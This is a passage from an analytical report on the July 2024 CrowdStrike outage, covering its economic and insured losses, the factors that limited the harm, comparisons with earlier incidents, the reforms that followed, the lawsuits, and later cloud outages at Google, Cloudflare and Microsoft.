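| Healthcare | $1,938 million | 36 percent |
| Banking | $1,149 million | 21 percent |
| Airlines | $860 million | 16 percent |
| Manufacturing | $36 million | Under 1 percent |
| All others | About $1,400 million | 26 percent |

Healthcare and banking bore 57 percent of the estimated loss, although they account for only 20 percent of Fortune 500 revenue. Airlines lost the most per company, about $143 million each, and their combined loss equaled 1.7 days of their normal revenue. The manufacturers' loss equaled less than six minutes of their sector's revenue.

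The 124 Fortune 500 companies that Parametrix counted as disrupted lost an average of $44 million each. Claims Journal gives this figure as the average for every Fortune 500 company, but the average across all 499 companies in the analysis would be about $11 million.

Delta's own figure allows a rough check on the model. If Delta lost $500 million, the model's total leaves about $360 million for the other five airlines, or $72 million each. At Delta's cost of $71,000 per cancelled flight, United's 1,500 cancellations would have cost about $107 million. The estimate for airlines is therefore plausible, though Delta lost far more than the average of $143 million. Healthcare, the largest part of the total, has no comparable check.

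The $5.4 billion covers only part of the worldwide cost. It excludes smaller American companies, nearly all foreign ones, public services and the time that passengers and patients lost. Parametrix also did not count effects that spread from affected companies to others, and said the overall impact was probably higher for this reason.

Guidewire Cyence, which also models cyber risk, estimated a much lower economic loss of $1 billion to $3 billion, according to a comparison in Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024). Even the top of that range is little more than half of Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate for the Fortune 500 alone. The two firms may have defined losses differently or made different assumptions about how long companies were down, but the gap is a good reason to treat the $5.4 billion figure as approximate.

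### What insurers expected to pay

Insurance covered only a small part of the losses, mainly because the outage was short. Cyber insurance policies usually have a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours before they cover lost business. In many policies, the insurer pays only for the hours after that. Suppose a company loses $100,000 an hour and is down for 10 hours, the average in the German survey. Its total loss is $1 million, but the payment depends on the policy:

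| Waiting period | Hours covered | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 6 | $600,000 |
| 8 hours | 2 | $200,000 |
| 12 hours | 0 | Nothing |

A large company also normally agrees to pay the first part of any loss itself, and its policy has an upper limit. Some policies cover attacks but not accidents. Many of the usual costs of an attack did not arise, because nobody had stolen data, demanded a ransom or damaged files. Parametrix assumed, based on past studies, that insurers would pay 10 to 20 percent of the loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion.

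Guy Carpenter instead took simulated disasters from existing risk models and chose those most similar to the CrowdStrike outage. It then adjusted them to match CrowdStrike's market share, the versions of Windows involved, and the speed and length of the outage. It counted only the business that companies lost because their own systems or a supplier's systems failed. By varying the severity, it arrived at a range of $300 million to $1 billion.

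CyberCube, a company that builds cyber risk models, estimated insured losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion while many systems were still down. The insurance data service PCS expected at least $250 million after surveying people in the cyber insurance market, according to Carrier Management (2024). The rating agency Fitch reported the highest figure on 22 July, citing early market estimates in the middle to high single-digit billions of dollars. Fitch also considered other types of insurance, such as travel and event cancellation.

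| Source of the estimate | Losses covered | Expected insurance payments |
|---|---|---|
| PCS | Cyber insurance | At least $250 million |
| Guy Carpenter | Cyber insurance worldwide | $300 million to $1 billion |
| CyberCube | Separate cyber policies worldwide | $400 million to $1.5 billion |
| Parametrix | Fortune 500 without Microsoft | $540 million to $1.08 billion |
| Fitch | Several types of insurance worldwide | Mid to high single-digit billions |

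All of these ranges except Fitch's overlap, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Guy Carpenter used other companies' models, including tools from CyberCube, so its estimate is not fully independent. Parametrix's range covers only 499 American companies, yet it is similar to Guy Carpenter's global range. If both are right, companies outside the Fortune 500 received very little from their insurers. That is possible, because large companies were much more likely to use CrowdStrike.

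CyberCube said the outage could become the largest single loss in about 20 years of cyber insurance, yet it estimated that the industry should expect a loss of this size every two to six years. At that rate, the chance of going 20 years without one would be at most about 3 percent. Losses this large were probably rarer in the past because the market was much smaller, so a similar outage ten years earlier would have cost insurers far less. Insurers were holding money for much worse events. In CyberCube's model, a one-in-200-year disaster could cost them 234 percent of their annual premiums, compared with 3 to 10 percent for this outage.

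### Modelled, claimed and measured losses

All the insurance estimates date from the first two weeks, before most companies had worked out what they had lost. Parametrix's $5.4 billion estimate also comes from a model. Delta calculated its own $500 million claim and has a reason to make it as large as it can justify. The total that insurers paid after checking each claim would be closer to a measured loss, but it would omit uninsured costs.

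Few companies gave early notice of possible insurance claims. According to Fortune, more than 75 clients of Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, did so on 19 July, and the number had passed 200 by early August. Companies often give notice to protect their right to claim later, before they know whether their loss is large enough to claim for, so some of these clients may have received nothing.

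Nearly a year after the outage, people in the cyber insurance industry described its financial effect as negligible, according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*. This fits the lower estimates better than Fitch's early figure, but it is a general impression, not a count of payments. After two large cloud outages in October 2025, Actuarial Review still used Parametrix's original estimate of the CrowdStrike outage's cost.

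Insurers could regard the cost as negligible even if their customers lost a great deal. If Parametrix's figures are right, Fortune 500 companies had to absorb between $4.3 billion and $4.9 billion in losses themselves.

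## What kept the harm limited

The faulty update crashed about 8.5 million computers, but it erased nothing on their disks, and a technician could repair most of them by deleting one file. Design decisions by CrowdStrike and Microsoft helped limit the harm, but so did luck, and a slightly different fault could have done much more damage.

### The fault was visible at once

Windows stops on purpose when it detects a serious error in the kernel. Microsoft's *Blue screen data* explains that continuing to run after such an error could corrupt data or make the system less secure. Stopping was therefore a safety measure, and the blue screen immediately showed customers that something was wrong.

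The error caused a crash only by chance. If the leftover data in memory had been zero or had happened to form a usable address, the sensor would have kept running.

For this mistake, a silent failure would have been better for customers, because their computers would have kept running even though the new rule might have missed some attacks. Visibility matters more when a fault causes harm that would otherwise go unnoticed.

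The attack on SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion program monitors computer networks, was of this kind. GAO, the US government's audit agency, reported in *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response (infographic)* (2021) that Russian intelligence hid a backdoor (a secret way in) in Orion updates, which nearly 18,000 customers received. SolarWinds' chief executive said in NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack* that customers had downloaded the code between March and June 2020. The security company FireEye didn't detect an intruder in its own network until November, so some customers had the backdoor for about eight months, whereas CrowdStrike's faulty file was available for 78 minutes.

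A silent fault is also harder to clean up. The attackers used the backdoor against only some of the customers who had it, including nine federal agencies, and investigators had to work out which ones. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that some agencies were still responding in January 2022, more than a year after the discovery. Agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence. On 19 July 2024, by contrast, a technician could usually tell whether a computer needed repair by looking at its screen.

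### The fault could not copy itself or erase files

CrowdStrike pointed out after the outage that the rule files contain no executable code. The mistake only made the sensor read from the wrong place. The fault therefore could not erase a disk or send itself to another computer. Because the design set these limits, withdrawing the file was enough to stop the spread.

In June 2017, attackers distributed the destructive software NotPetya through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Withdrawing that update would not have stopped NotPetya, because it copied itself across networks. At the shipping company Maersk, it entered through an office in Odessa and spread across the worldwide network. In Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, Maersk's security chief, Andrew Powell, said most of the damage happened within seven minutes. Maersk's staff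 needed six to eight hours to shut the network down, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025).

NotPetya destroyed 49,000 of Maersk's laptops and both the main and backup copies of its directory of users and computers. Only eight of the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office still worked. If the CrowdStrike fault had been able to spread from computer to computer as NotPetya did, it could also have reached computers that did not run Falcon.

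A file without executable code can still do damage if the program that reads it can remove other files. On 21 April 2010 the security company McAfee sent out faulty virus definitions, the equivalent of CrowdStrike's detection rules. Silicon UK's *McAfee Update Breaks Windows XP Systems* reported that the definitions caused McAfee's software to wrongly flag a core Windows file as a threat and quarantine it. The computers then crashed or restarted endlessly.

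Falcon can also act against files, as it did in CrowdStrike's automated repair. A wrong entry on its list of known harmful files could presumably disable part of Windows, so it was partly luck that the mistake of 19 July was in a component that only compares text.

### The computers failed in the same way

Nearly all the affected computers crashed for the same reason, so one set of instructions worked for most of them. This uniformity had caused backup servers to fail along with the main ones, but it also made the repair easier to find and share. The repair was also easier because Falcon keeps its rules in separate files. Technicians could start Windows in safe mode, which does not load the sensor, and delete one file while leaving the rest of the sensor in place.

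McAfee's customers had a harder time finding the right repair. The company told Silicon UK's sister publication that it could not offer a single fix because the update affected computers in different ways. Some showed a blue screen, some lost their connection to servers and others kept restarting. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, added that the tool many companies used to distribute virus definitions had probably spread the bad file faster. The tool could not undo the damage because the affected computers had lost their network connection.

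The McAfee failure was much smaller. McAfee said it affected less than half of one percent of its business customers, and IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe* mentions guesses of up to 300,000 computers. It also cites a technology executive's estimate of 30 minutes of manual work per PC, or up to 150,000 hours. At that rate, repairing the 8.5 million computers affected in 2024 would have taken 4.25 million hours, about twice the basic estimate of 2.1 million.

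### Some computers escaped

Mac and Linux computers kept running because they do not use Channel File 291. CrowdStrike kept the Windows rules separate by design, but it was luck that this fault was in a Windows file. Three months earlier, a CrowdStrike update had reportedly crashed one lab's Linux servers. If Linux servers had also failed in July, many of the websites and cloud services that administrators used to find instructions could have gone down. Maersk benefited from a similar mix of systems in 2017. The NotPetya malware did not infect its Linux machines, mainframes or main storage network, so the company could still recover data from backups.

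Windows computers that were offline for the whole 78 minutes also escaped. This was mostly luck, although CrowdStrike kept the period short by withdrawing the file. It had released the file just after midnight in New York, when many American office computers were off. McAfee had sent out its faulty update mid-morning New York time.

The German survey of affected companies gives a rough idea of how much the time of day mattered. Servers were mostly on all night. If PCs and laptops at the directly affected companies had failed at the same rate as the servers, about 60 percent more of them would have needed repair.

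Maersk was even luckier. A power cut in Lagos had taken one of its directory servers offline before NotPetya could reach it. Staff removed the server's hard drive, and the company jet flew it out of Nigeria so that technicians could rebuild the network from it. Adam Banks, who led Maersk's technology response, told a 2025 conference that this saved up to four weeks. Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* describes the Lagos copy as the only reason Maersk recovered. A company can get the same protection by deliberately keeping a copy of its directory offline, as Powell recommended.

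The table compares the four incidents.

| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | McAfee, 2010 | NotPetya, 2017 | SolarWinds, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Mistake | Mistake | Attack | Attack |
| When victims could notice | At once | At once | Within minutes | After months |
| Copied itself | No | No | Yes | No |
| Effect on stored files | None | Removed a Windows file | Destroyed them | Gave spies access |
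| Main repair | Delete one file | Several possible fixes | Rebuild the computers | Find and remove intruders |

### If the disks had needed rebuilding

CrowdStrike's rule files could not have wiped a disk, but an attacker who controlled a security company's updates might be able to send out code that did. Suppose such an update reached the same 8.5 million computers, and technicians had to erase each disk and reinstall everything:

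total work = 8,500,000 × hours of work per computer

Planned upgrades suggest a low figure for the hours of labour per computer. The U.S. Army's *Successful Modernization Starts with Planning* describes an office that set up its own workbench for moving computers to Windows 10 and handled seven to ten a day. If one technician handled eight in an eight-hour day, each computer took one hour of labour; if a team of four handled the same eight, each took four.

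Maersk's experience suggests higher figures. In ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya*, its chairman said the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. Banks put the workforce at 2,000 Maersk staff and 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM. If all 12,000 worked 12 hours a day for ten days, they spent about 29 hours per machine. But Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* counts only about 130 of its own people. With those 130 and Maersk's 2,000 staff, the figure is about 5 hours per machine.

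| Assumption | Hours per computer | Total work | Compared with the actual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One technician at a prepared workbench | 1 | 8.5 million hours | 4 times |
| Maersk's staff and Deloitte's 130 | 5 | 43 million hours | 20 times |
| All 12,000 people at Maersk | 29 | 247 million hours | 116 times |

The highest total is probably too high, because many of the 12,000 people must have done other work. The lowest leaves out the extra work of restoring servers and their applications. A hospital's experience fits the middle figure. After a ransomware attack in October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center had to wipe and rebuild more than 1,300 servers. In *Written testimony* to Congress, Leffler (2023), the hospital's president, described a month of work around the clock. If ten people were on duty at any time, each server took about 5.5 hours of labor.

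At one to five hours per computer, a reasonable range for the 8.5 million computers is 8.5 to 43 million hours. A company with 10,000 crashed computers and 20 technicians could have finished the repair itself in just over ten 12-hour shifts, but it would need about 42 shifts at one hour per computer and about 208 at five hours, or nearly seven months without a day off.

Help from outside would also be scarce. In 2017, Maersk borrowed cloud engineers from companies that NotPetya had not affected. By Banks's count, it had one outside helper for about every five machines it rebuilt. At that ratio, 8.5 million computers would need 1.7 million helpers. Maersk also could not find enough USB sticks in the shops to send the new software to its offices.

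For comparison, the Pentagon planned to upgrade 4 million computers to Windows 10 within a year, according to eWeek's *DoD to Perform 4 Million Windows 10 Upgrades Within a Year*. It had time to prepare, and the computers still worked and could often receive the upgrade remotely.

Reinstalling Windows would not restore files lost in an attack. The Vermont hospital had good backups for nearly all its servers, but its applications were not all fully usable again until early January 2021. By design, NotPetya destroyed backups that it could reach over the network. If an attack on 8.5 million computers did the same, some organisations could lose records permanently, however many technicians they had.

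### Whether the outage shows that society can learn by trial and error

The outage supports the hopeful view that society can manage risky technology by trial and error, repairing what breaks and preventing it from happening again, at least for failures like this one. It ended within days for most customers. Microsoft could assign more than 5,000 support engineers to it, and customers still had electricity, phones and some working computers. Investigators had crash reports to study, and CrowdStrike published its full explanation in less than three weeks.

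CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) states that this scenario is "now incapable of recurring". That claim covers only one file and one mismatch, and the earlier history is less encouraging. McAfee promised better checks after its 2010 failure, and IEEE Spectrum's writer recalled that a similar promise had followed a faulty update in 2008. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive during the 2024 outage, had been McAfee's chief technology officer in 2010. McAfee's routine security update that year had also disabled computers so badly that nobody could repair them over the network, and the 2024 outage repeated the problem on a far larger scale.

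Trial and error also requires people to notice the error and still be able to correct it. SolarWinds' customers could not learn from the backdoor until they knew it was there, and a fault that made an AI system give plausible wrong answers might be just as hard to notice. Powell described part of Maersk's recovery from NotPetya as "an extinction-level event". Maersk survived, with help from a power cut, and so was able to learn from the attack and improve its defenses.

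A record of successful recoveries is weak evidence that the next failure will be recoverable. Suppose one large failure in ten did damage that nobody could repair. Ten failures in a row would still all end in recovery about 35 percent of the time:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

This calculation treats the failures as similar and independent. If software gains more control over other systems, the next failure could be worse than the earlier ones suggest.

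Raghavan and Schneier defend a more careful form of trial and error, in which engineers deliberately and repeatedly break their own systems. Their example is Chaos Monkey, which Netflix uses to cause failures in its own service so that its engineers have to make the service more resilient. Engineers can choose when to run such a test and how much to put at risk. A hospital could test its offline backups by using them to rebuild a few spare servers while its main servers are still running.

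## What was changed afterwards and whether later updates failed in the same way

By the time CrowdStrike published its root cause analysis on 6 August 2024, it had written fixes for the defect and begun releasing detection rules in stages. Microsoft then set rules for how every security company in its partner program releases updates. Neither change covered the other companies whose software runs much of the internet, and Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft all had large outages in the next two and a half years.

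### What CrowdStrike repaired

CrowdStrike first had to make sure that no new rule could crash the faulty sensors still on customers' computers. It changed the validator to accept only a wildcard in field 21, so that no rule could make the sensor try to read the missing value.

On 25 July CrowdStrike added the missing bounds check to the sensor's code, and a second check that the sensor supplies as many values as a rule expects. It also fixed the sensor so that it supplies all 21 values. Customers receive changes to the program code only in a new version of the sensor, so the company prepared a repaired release of version 7.11 and every later version, due by 9 August.

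These repairs deal with one mistake, but CrowdStrike's new tests could catch others because they put a specific pattern in each field of every template. A template with 21 fields needs 21 tests. Trying every combination of wildcards and patterns would take about 2.1 million, so CrowdStrike chose the smaller set. Those tests would have caught the fault of 19 July, but they could miss one that appears only when two particular fields both have a pattern. The company also began to test every new rule before release, whereas previously it had stress-tested only a template's first rule.

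The staged rollout gives the broadest protection because it can reveal a fault that nobody thought to test for. A new rule now goes to a small canary group and then to larger and larger groups, which CrowdStrike calls rings. After each step, the company waits and collects data from the sensors, then either continues or withdraws the rule. The root cause analysis does not give the ring sizes or waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell how many computers a faulty rule could still crash.

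Customers also gained control over where and when they receive new rules, and can subscribe to release notes. An airline, for example, can now send a new rule to its office laptops before its check-in terminals. The terminals lack the newest protection in the meantime, and the delay helps only if the laptops or other customers' machines receive the rule early enough to reveal a fault.

CrowdStrike's two outside reviewers ruled out an attack through the flaw and were also due to check the quality of the sensor's code. The company announced a separate review of its whole process from development to release. The root cause analysis was written when the reviews had just started and contains no results on that process. Customers must therefore rely mainly on the company's own description of the staged system.

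### Microsoft's rules for security companies

On 10 September 2024, Microsoft met security companies and government officials to discuss how to prevent another such outage. The companies belonged to the Microsoft Virus Initiative, its program for makers of Windows security products. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) describes work on shared safe deployment practices, above all gradual release with the ability to pause or reverse an update. It also describes work on a way for security products to do more outside the kernel.

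David Weston, the Microsoft vice president responsible for Windows security, thought gradual release mattered far more than keeping security software out of the kernel. In SecurityWeek's *Microsoft’s Take on Kernel Access and Safe Deployment Following CrowdStrike Incident*, he argued that a security program outside the kernel can still stop a computer from starting if it deletes the wrong file. McAfee's failure in 2010, when its software quarantined a core Windows file, supports this. Keeping the software out of the kernel would not have helped McAfee's customers, but a staged release would have.

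Microsoft could not have caught the faulty rule by inspecting it because, according to Weston, only CrowdStrike knew how to interpret its channel files. For the same reason, Microsoft has difficulty checking whether a vendor releases its rules gradually. Weston conceded that technical enforcement would be a challenge and preferred to rely on openness. If a vendor did not comply, Microsoft could refuse to sign its kernel drivers. Windows normally refuses to load unsigned drivers, so this would be a severe penalty, but it would also leave the vendor's customers less protected. Microsoft might hesitate to use it against a large company.

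In April 2025, Microsoft made gradual release a condition of its program. Vendors have to send updates to one group at a time, monitor the effects and test their incident response procedures. This was probably the most important reform outside CrowdStrike, because it also covered detection rules, and many companies had released only program code gradually.

The move out of the kernel went more slowly. In July 2025, Microsoft gave selected vendors a private preview of a system that lets security products run as ordinary applications. Vendors can use the preview to build and test new products, while their customers' existing products can stay in the kernel. Weston had told SecurityWeek that Microsoft aimed to offer an equivalent option in user mode and had no plans to revoke anyone's kernel access, although that could change.

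Several vendors doubted that security products could work as well in user mode as in the kernel. The Slovak security company ESET said at the time of the September meeting that kernel access had to remain an option, so that products could detect and block future threats. It also opposed any change that weakened security, slowed computers down or limited customers' choice of product. CrowdStrike wrote that Windows still needed significant work before a robust security product could do without a kernel driver. Microsoft evidently accepted some of these objections, since its own list of problems to solve included performance and protection against tampering.

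The vendors also had commercial reasons to object. Microsoft would gain an advantage if a rule forced them out of the kernel while letting its own product, Defender, stay. But vendors could test the concern about performance by running the same product inside and outside the kernel, attacking it in the same ways, and measuring how many attacks it misses and how much it slows the computer.

Microsoft also addressed the repair problem with a feature called Quick Machine Recovery, which it announced in November 2024 and released for Windows 11 in August 2025. When a computer repeatedly fails to start, it opens the Windows recovery environment, a small separate system that does not load programs such as Falcon. The computer then connects to the network, searches Microsoft's update service for a fix and installs it.

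In July 2024, a fix sent through Quick Machine Recovery could have deleted Channel File 291 without a technician at the keyboard. Microsoft would first have had to prepare and test the fix, and each computer would have needed a network connection. The feature's first release worked only with network cables and Wi-Fi networks that use a simple password, whereas many companies use Wi-Fi that checks a certificate on each device. On business computers, administrators also had to turn the feature on. In a similar outage, it could save many of the visits that technicians made in 2024, but organisations would have to set it up and try it beforehand.

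### Who has paid for the outage

In May 2025, Judge Ellerbe ruled that Delta could pursue claims for gross negligence and computer trespass. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, the trespass claim rests on Delta's statement that it had chosen not to receive automatic updates. If that choice covered detection rules, CrowdStrike arguably changed Delta's computers without permission. The judge also allowed the part of Delta's fraud claim about CrowdStrike's alleged promise not to introduce an unauthorized "back door", but dismissed the part about statements made before the companies signed their contract in June 2022. Delta had already withdrawn a product liability claim.

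The contract may matter more than any of these claims, because it limits what either company owes the other and excludes indirect losses, which could include most of Delta's lost ticket sales. Delta wants at least $500 million, but CrowdStrike's lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, expects the limit to keep any damages in the single-digit millions. Delta argued that the court should let it seek more than the contract allows, but the judge did not find its general arguments persuasive. Georgia courts have generally refused to let contracts limit liability for gross negligence, so Delta's gross negligence claim is probably its best chance of recovering a large sum.

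CrowdStrike's share price fell by about a third in the weeks after the outage, and shareholders sued, accusing the company of misleading them about how carefully it tested updates. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the suit in January 2026 because the shareholders had not shown that CrowdStrike intended to deceive them, and an error in testing is not enough to establish securities fraud.

United Airlines claimed on its cyber insurance for losses from the outage. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that the airline put its covered loss at $113.7 million. It had up to $200 million of insurance, which applied after United had paid the first $50 million. According to United's complaint, seven insurers reviewed the loss and paid, while Homesite refused to pay its $5 million share.

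United and its cyber insurer, Homesite, disagree about whether United's policy covers $20.4 million that the airline spent on hotels, meals, cash and travel credits for stranded passengers. United says that federal rules required these payments and that the policy covers compensation an airline is legally liable to pay. Homesite has asked the court to rule that it owes nothing. *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* (Romero, 2026) reports that the insurer believes a payout would let United recover the same loss twice. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* adds Homesite's reason, that third parties have already fully compensated the airline.

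Several insurers examined United's claim before paying, so it is a useful check on the earlier loss estimates. United cancelled more than 1,600 flights, so its covered loss was about $71,000 per cancelled flight, almost exactly the same as Delta's. The match may be partly a coincidence, since an insurance policy and an airline's accounts define losses differently. But it makes Delta's $500 million figure more believable as a measure of what Delta lost, whoever turns out to be responsible.

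If the $113.7 million includes the $50 million that United bore itself, its insurers were responsible for up to $63.7 million, or 56 percent. Parametrix had expected insurers to cover only 10 to 20 percent of losses across the largest American companies, so United had unusually generous insurance, or at least a loss large enough to claim on it.

### Whether the costs are large enough to change conduct

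CrowdStrike is not a defendant in the United case, and its customers and their insurers have borne most of the known costs. An insurer that pays a claim can often sue the company that caused the loss, but it usually has no greater rights than the customer it insured. The limits in CrowdStrike's contracts could therefore protect CrowdStrike again.

A rough calculation shows how much prevention different levels of liability would justify. If one update in 40,000 causes an outage like that of July 2024, and extra checks would always prevent it, then:

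worthwhile spending per update = cost to CrowdStrike of one outage ÷ 40,000

| Cost that CrowdStrike bears | Worthwhile spending per update |
|---|---|
| $9 million, the most its lawyer expects to owe Delta | $225 |
| $500 million, Delta's claim in full | $12,500 |
| $5.4 billion, Parametrix's estimate for the largest companies | $135,000 |

Once the company has built an automated test and a short first rollout stage, they cost very little per update, so even $225 might justify them. That amount would not pay for a team of engineers to examine each rule. A supplier that bore the whole $5.4 billion loss could afford such a review 10 to 12 times a day.

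This calculation leaves out lost business, which could have cost CrowdStrike far more than lawsuits. But the company beat its quarterly sales and profit expectations after the outage, according to CRN, and its chief executive described a "comeback story" in March 2025. CrowdStrike's revenue was about $3.95 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, so it took in $9 million about every 20 hours. Delta's full claim would equal more than six weeks of revenue.

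CrowdStrike nevertheless changed its release process within weeks, before any judge had ruled. Embarrassment, worried customers and a summons to Congress were apparently enough to prompt the change. Those pressures are strongest just after a failure and on the company that caused it. A company that has not had such an outage has less reason to spend money on preventing one. Legal liability could have more effect on such a company because it applies before anything goes wrong.

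Early figures from Microsoft's November 2026 outage suggest that suppliers still bear little of the cost. Claims Journal's *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (2026) reports estimates of insured cyber losses worldwide, which overlap with Guy Carpenter's range of $300 million to $1 billion for the CrowdStrike outage. Microsoft's shares were down only about 1 percent on the first trading day after it explained the cause to customers.

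### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud failed on 12 June 2025 when a policy change triggered faulty code that had passed a gradual release. The failure disrupted Google's own services and many other companies' websites and apps around the world. Google's incident report traces it to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to a Google service is authorised and within the customer's limits.

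On 29 May Google added a new kind of limit check to Service Control, and the code crashed if a value was empty. On 12 June someone added a policy with blank fields to a database. Google copies such data around the world within seconds, so Service Control crashed in every region.

Like CrowdStrike, Google had released the code in stages but not the data. Nearly a year after CrowdStrike's report, Google had still not applied the lesson that data that can change what a program does should also be released in stages. Google also acknowledged in its report that the new code had no proper error handling and no feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few users at a time.

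Google responded much faster than CrowdStrike could have recovered. Its engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. Within 40 minutes, they had turned off the faulty part of the program everywhere, using a "red button" they had built into it.

One large region, in the central United States, took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. When all copies of Service Control restarted there together, they overloaded a database they depended on. Engineers had to limit how many started at once and send some of the traffic elsewhere. Programs can avoid this kind of overload by waiting a random time before trying again and waiting longer after each failure, but Service Control did not do this.

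### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025 many of those sites began to show error pages. Cloudflare reported that the trouble started when a change to a database's permissions made a routine query return duplicate rows.

Cloudflare used that query to build a file for its bot detection system. The file lists the characteristics of a web request that a machine-learning model uses to estimate whether a person or a program sent the request. It normally listed about 60 characteristics, and the software that read it allowed up to 200. The duplicates pushed the file over that limit. The software could not load the model's inputs and stopped with an error, which also stopped much of the traffic passing through it.

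Unlike CrowdStrike's sensor in July 2024, Cloudflare's software checked the size of its input. But the programmers had not given it a safe way to continue when the check failed, such as rejecting the new file and continuing to use the previous one. Cloudflare had not applied the lesson that a program should keep working when it receives bad data from its own company. Afterwards, Cloudflare planned to check the files it produces as strictly as files from customers, and to add more switches for turning features off across its network.

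Cloudflare sent a new copy of the file to its whole network every few minutes, without trying it on part of the network first. But it made the database change gradually, which made the problem harder to diagnose. Each new file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network recovered and then failed again. Engineers at first suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' systems, happened to fail at the same time.

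Failures began at about 11:20 UTC. Cloudflare stopped producing the bad files at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30, but some services did not return to normal until 17:06. Releasing the file in stages could have limited the damage and helped engineers find the cause, because only the computers with the new file would have failed.

### Microsoft 365, November 2026

On 12 November 2026, a Microsoft outage disabled Outlook email, Teams chat and video, and many other workplace tools for much of a day. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes this to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers, which connect users to their mailboxes. The defect was in a configuration that Microsoft used only for this service, so it did not affect ordinary Windows computers.

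Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the defect arrived in a July update, which passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. Under heavy load, however, parts of one Windows process spent more and more time waiting for one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had concentrated its tests on weaker machines, where it expected an overload to appear first.

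Microsoft had therefore followed the best-known lesson of the 2024 outage by testing the update and releasing it in stages. But its tests, like CrowdStrike's, could not trigger the fault. Microsoft would have needed to test with realistic traffic on its newest servers to find it.

Three ordinary conditions then coincided: some servers were out of service, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways as email, and the North American working day was reaching its peak. Microsoft's preliminary report put the missing servers at nearly 14 percent of capacity and attributed their absence to an unrelated issue. The final report attributes it to planned maintenance.

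The loss of 14 percent would have raised the load on each remaining server by about 16 percent if the traffic spread evenly:

load on each remaining server = normal load ÷ share of servers still working

When a server stopped responding, an automatic system sent its traffic to others, which then failed too. This rerouting would have helped if a few servers had broken down independently. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive. If the remaining 20 percent had received all the traffic, each would have faced five times its normal load.

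Microsoft first moved the Teams traffic just after 8 p.m. in New York on 11 November. According to The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026), individual servers then failed for 15 hours before the company realised, at about 11:30 a.m. the next day, that it had a larger problem. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of the final report, puts the start of the impact at 16:20 UTC, or 11:20 a.m. in New York. Microsoft therefore noticed the larger problem within about ten minutes of the official start, but had missed hours of earlier warnings.

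Microsoft needed about 15 more hours to begin installing a fix. It first tried to reverse recent updates, which didn't help because the defect was months old. CrowdStrike's flaw had also been on computers for months, but CrowdStrike could stop the spread by withdrawing the rule that had triggered the flaw. A combination of traffic and missing servers triggered Microsoft's defect, so Microsoft had no new release to withdraw. Its engineers had to find the old defect and write an update that restored the earlier code.

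Servers restarted, then failed again when the waiting traffic reached them, much as Google's had in 2025. The impact ended at 16:10 UTC on 13 November, almost 24 hours after it began.

| | Trigger | Was the trigger released in stages? | Time to stop the fault | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Detection rule | No | 78 minutes | Nearly 11 days to about 99 percent of sensors |
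| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Policy with blank fields | No | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes in the slowest region, longer for some products |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized data file | No | About 3 hours | Nearly 6 hours |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Heavy load with fewer servers | It was not a release | About 15 hours to begin the fix | Nearly 24 hours |

The companies with later failures recovered sooner mainly because the broken computers were their own servers, which their engineers could reach over the network. Microsoft still took the longest of the three because its engineers did not know what to reverse.

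### Patches that caused outages in 2026

Several other large organisations had technical failures in the same week as Microsoft, including the bank JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator. The government said it had no sign that the failures were linked or that attackers had caused them. But Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, link some recent outages indirectly to AI. AI tools were finding security flaws in widely used software, and some of the patches that organisations hurried to install were causing failures.

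The best-known example is an outage at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. In October 2026, AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites. On 17 November, the NSA's internal network for classified messages began to fail during maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not restarted as expected after the PHP patches. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reported that multiple sources gave the same cause.

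The evidence that a patch caused the outage is fairly strong, but the connection with AI is less certain. Matishak (2026) noted in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that it was unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw. Nobody has published a count of outages caused by such patches, so it is unclear how common they are. Microsoft said that AI and AI agents did not cause its own outage.

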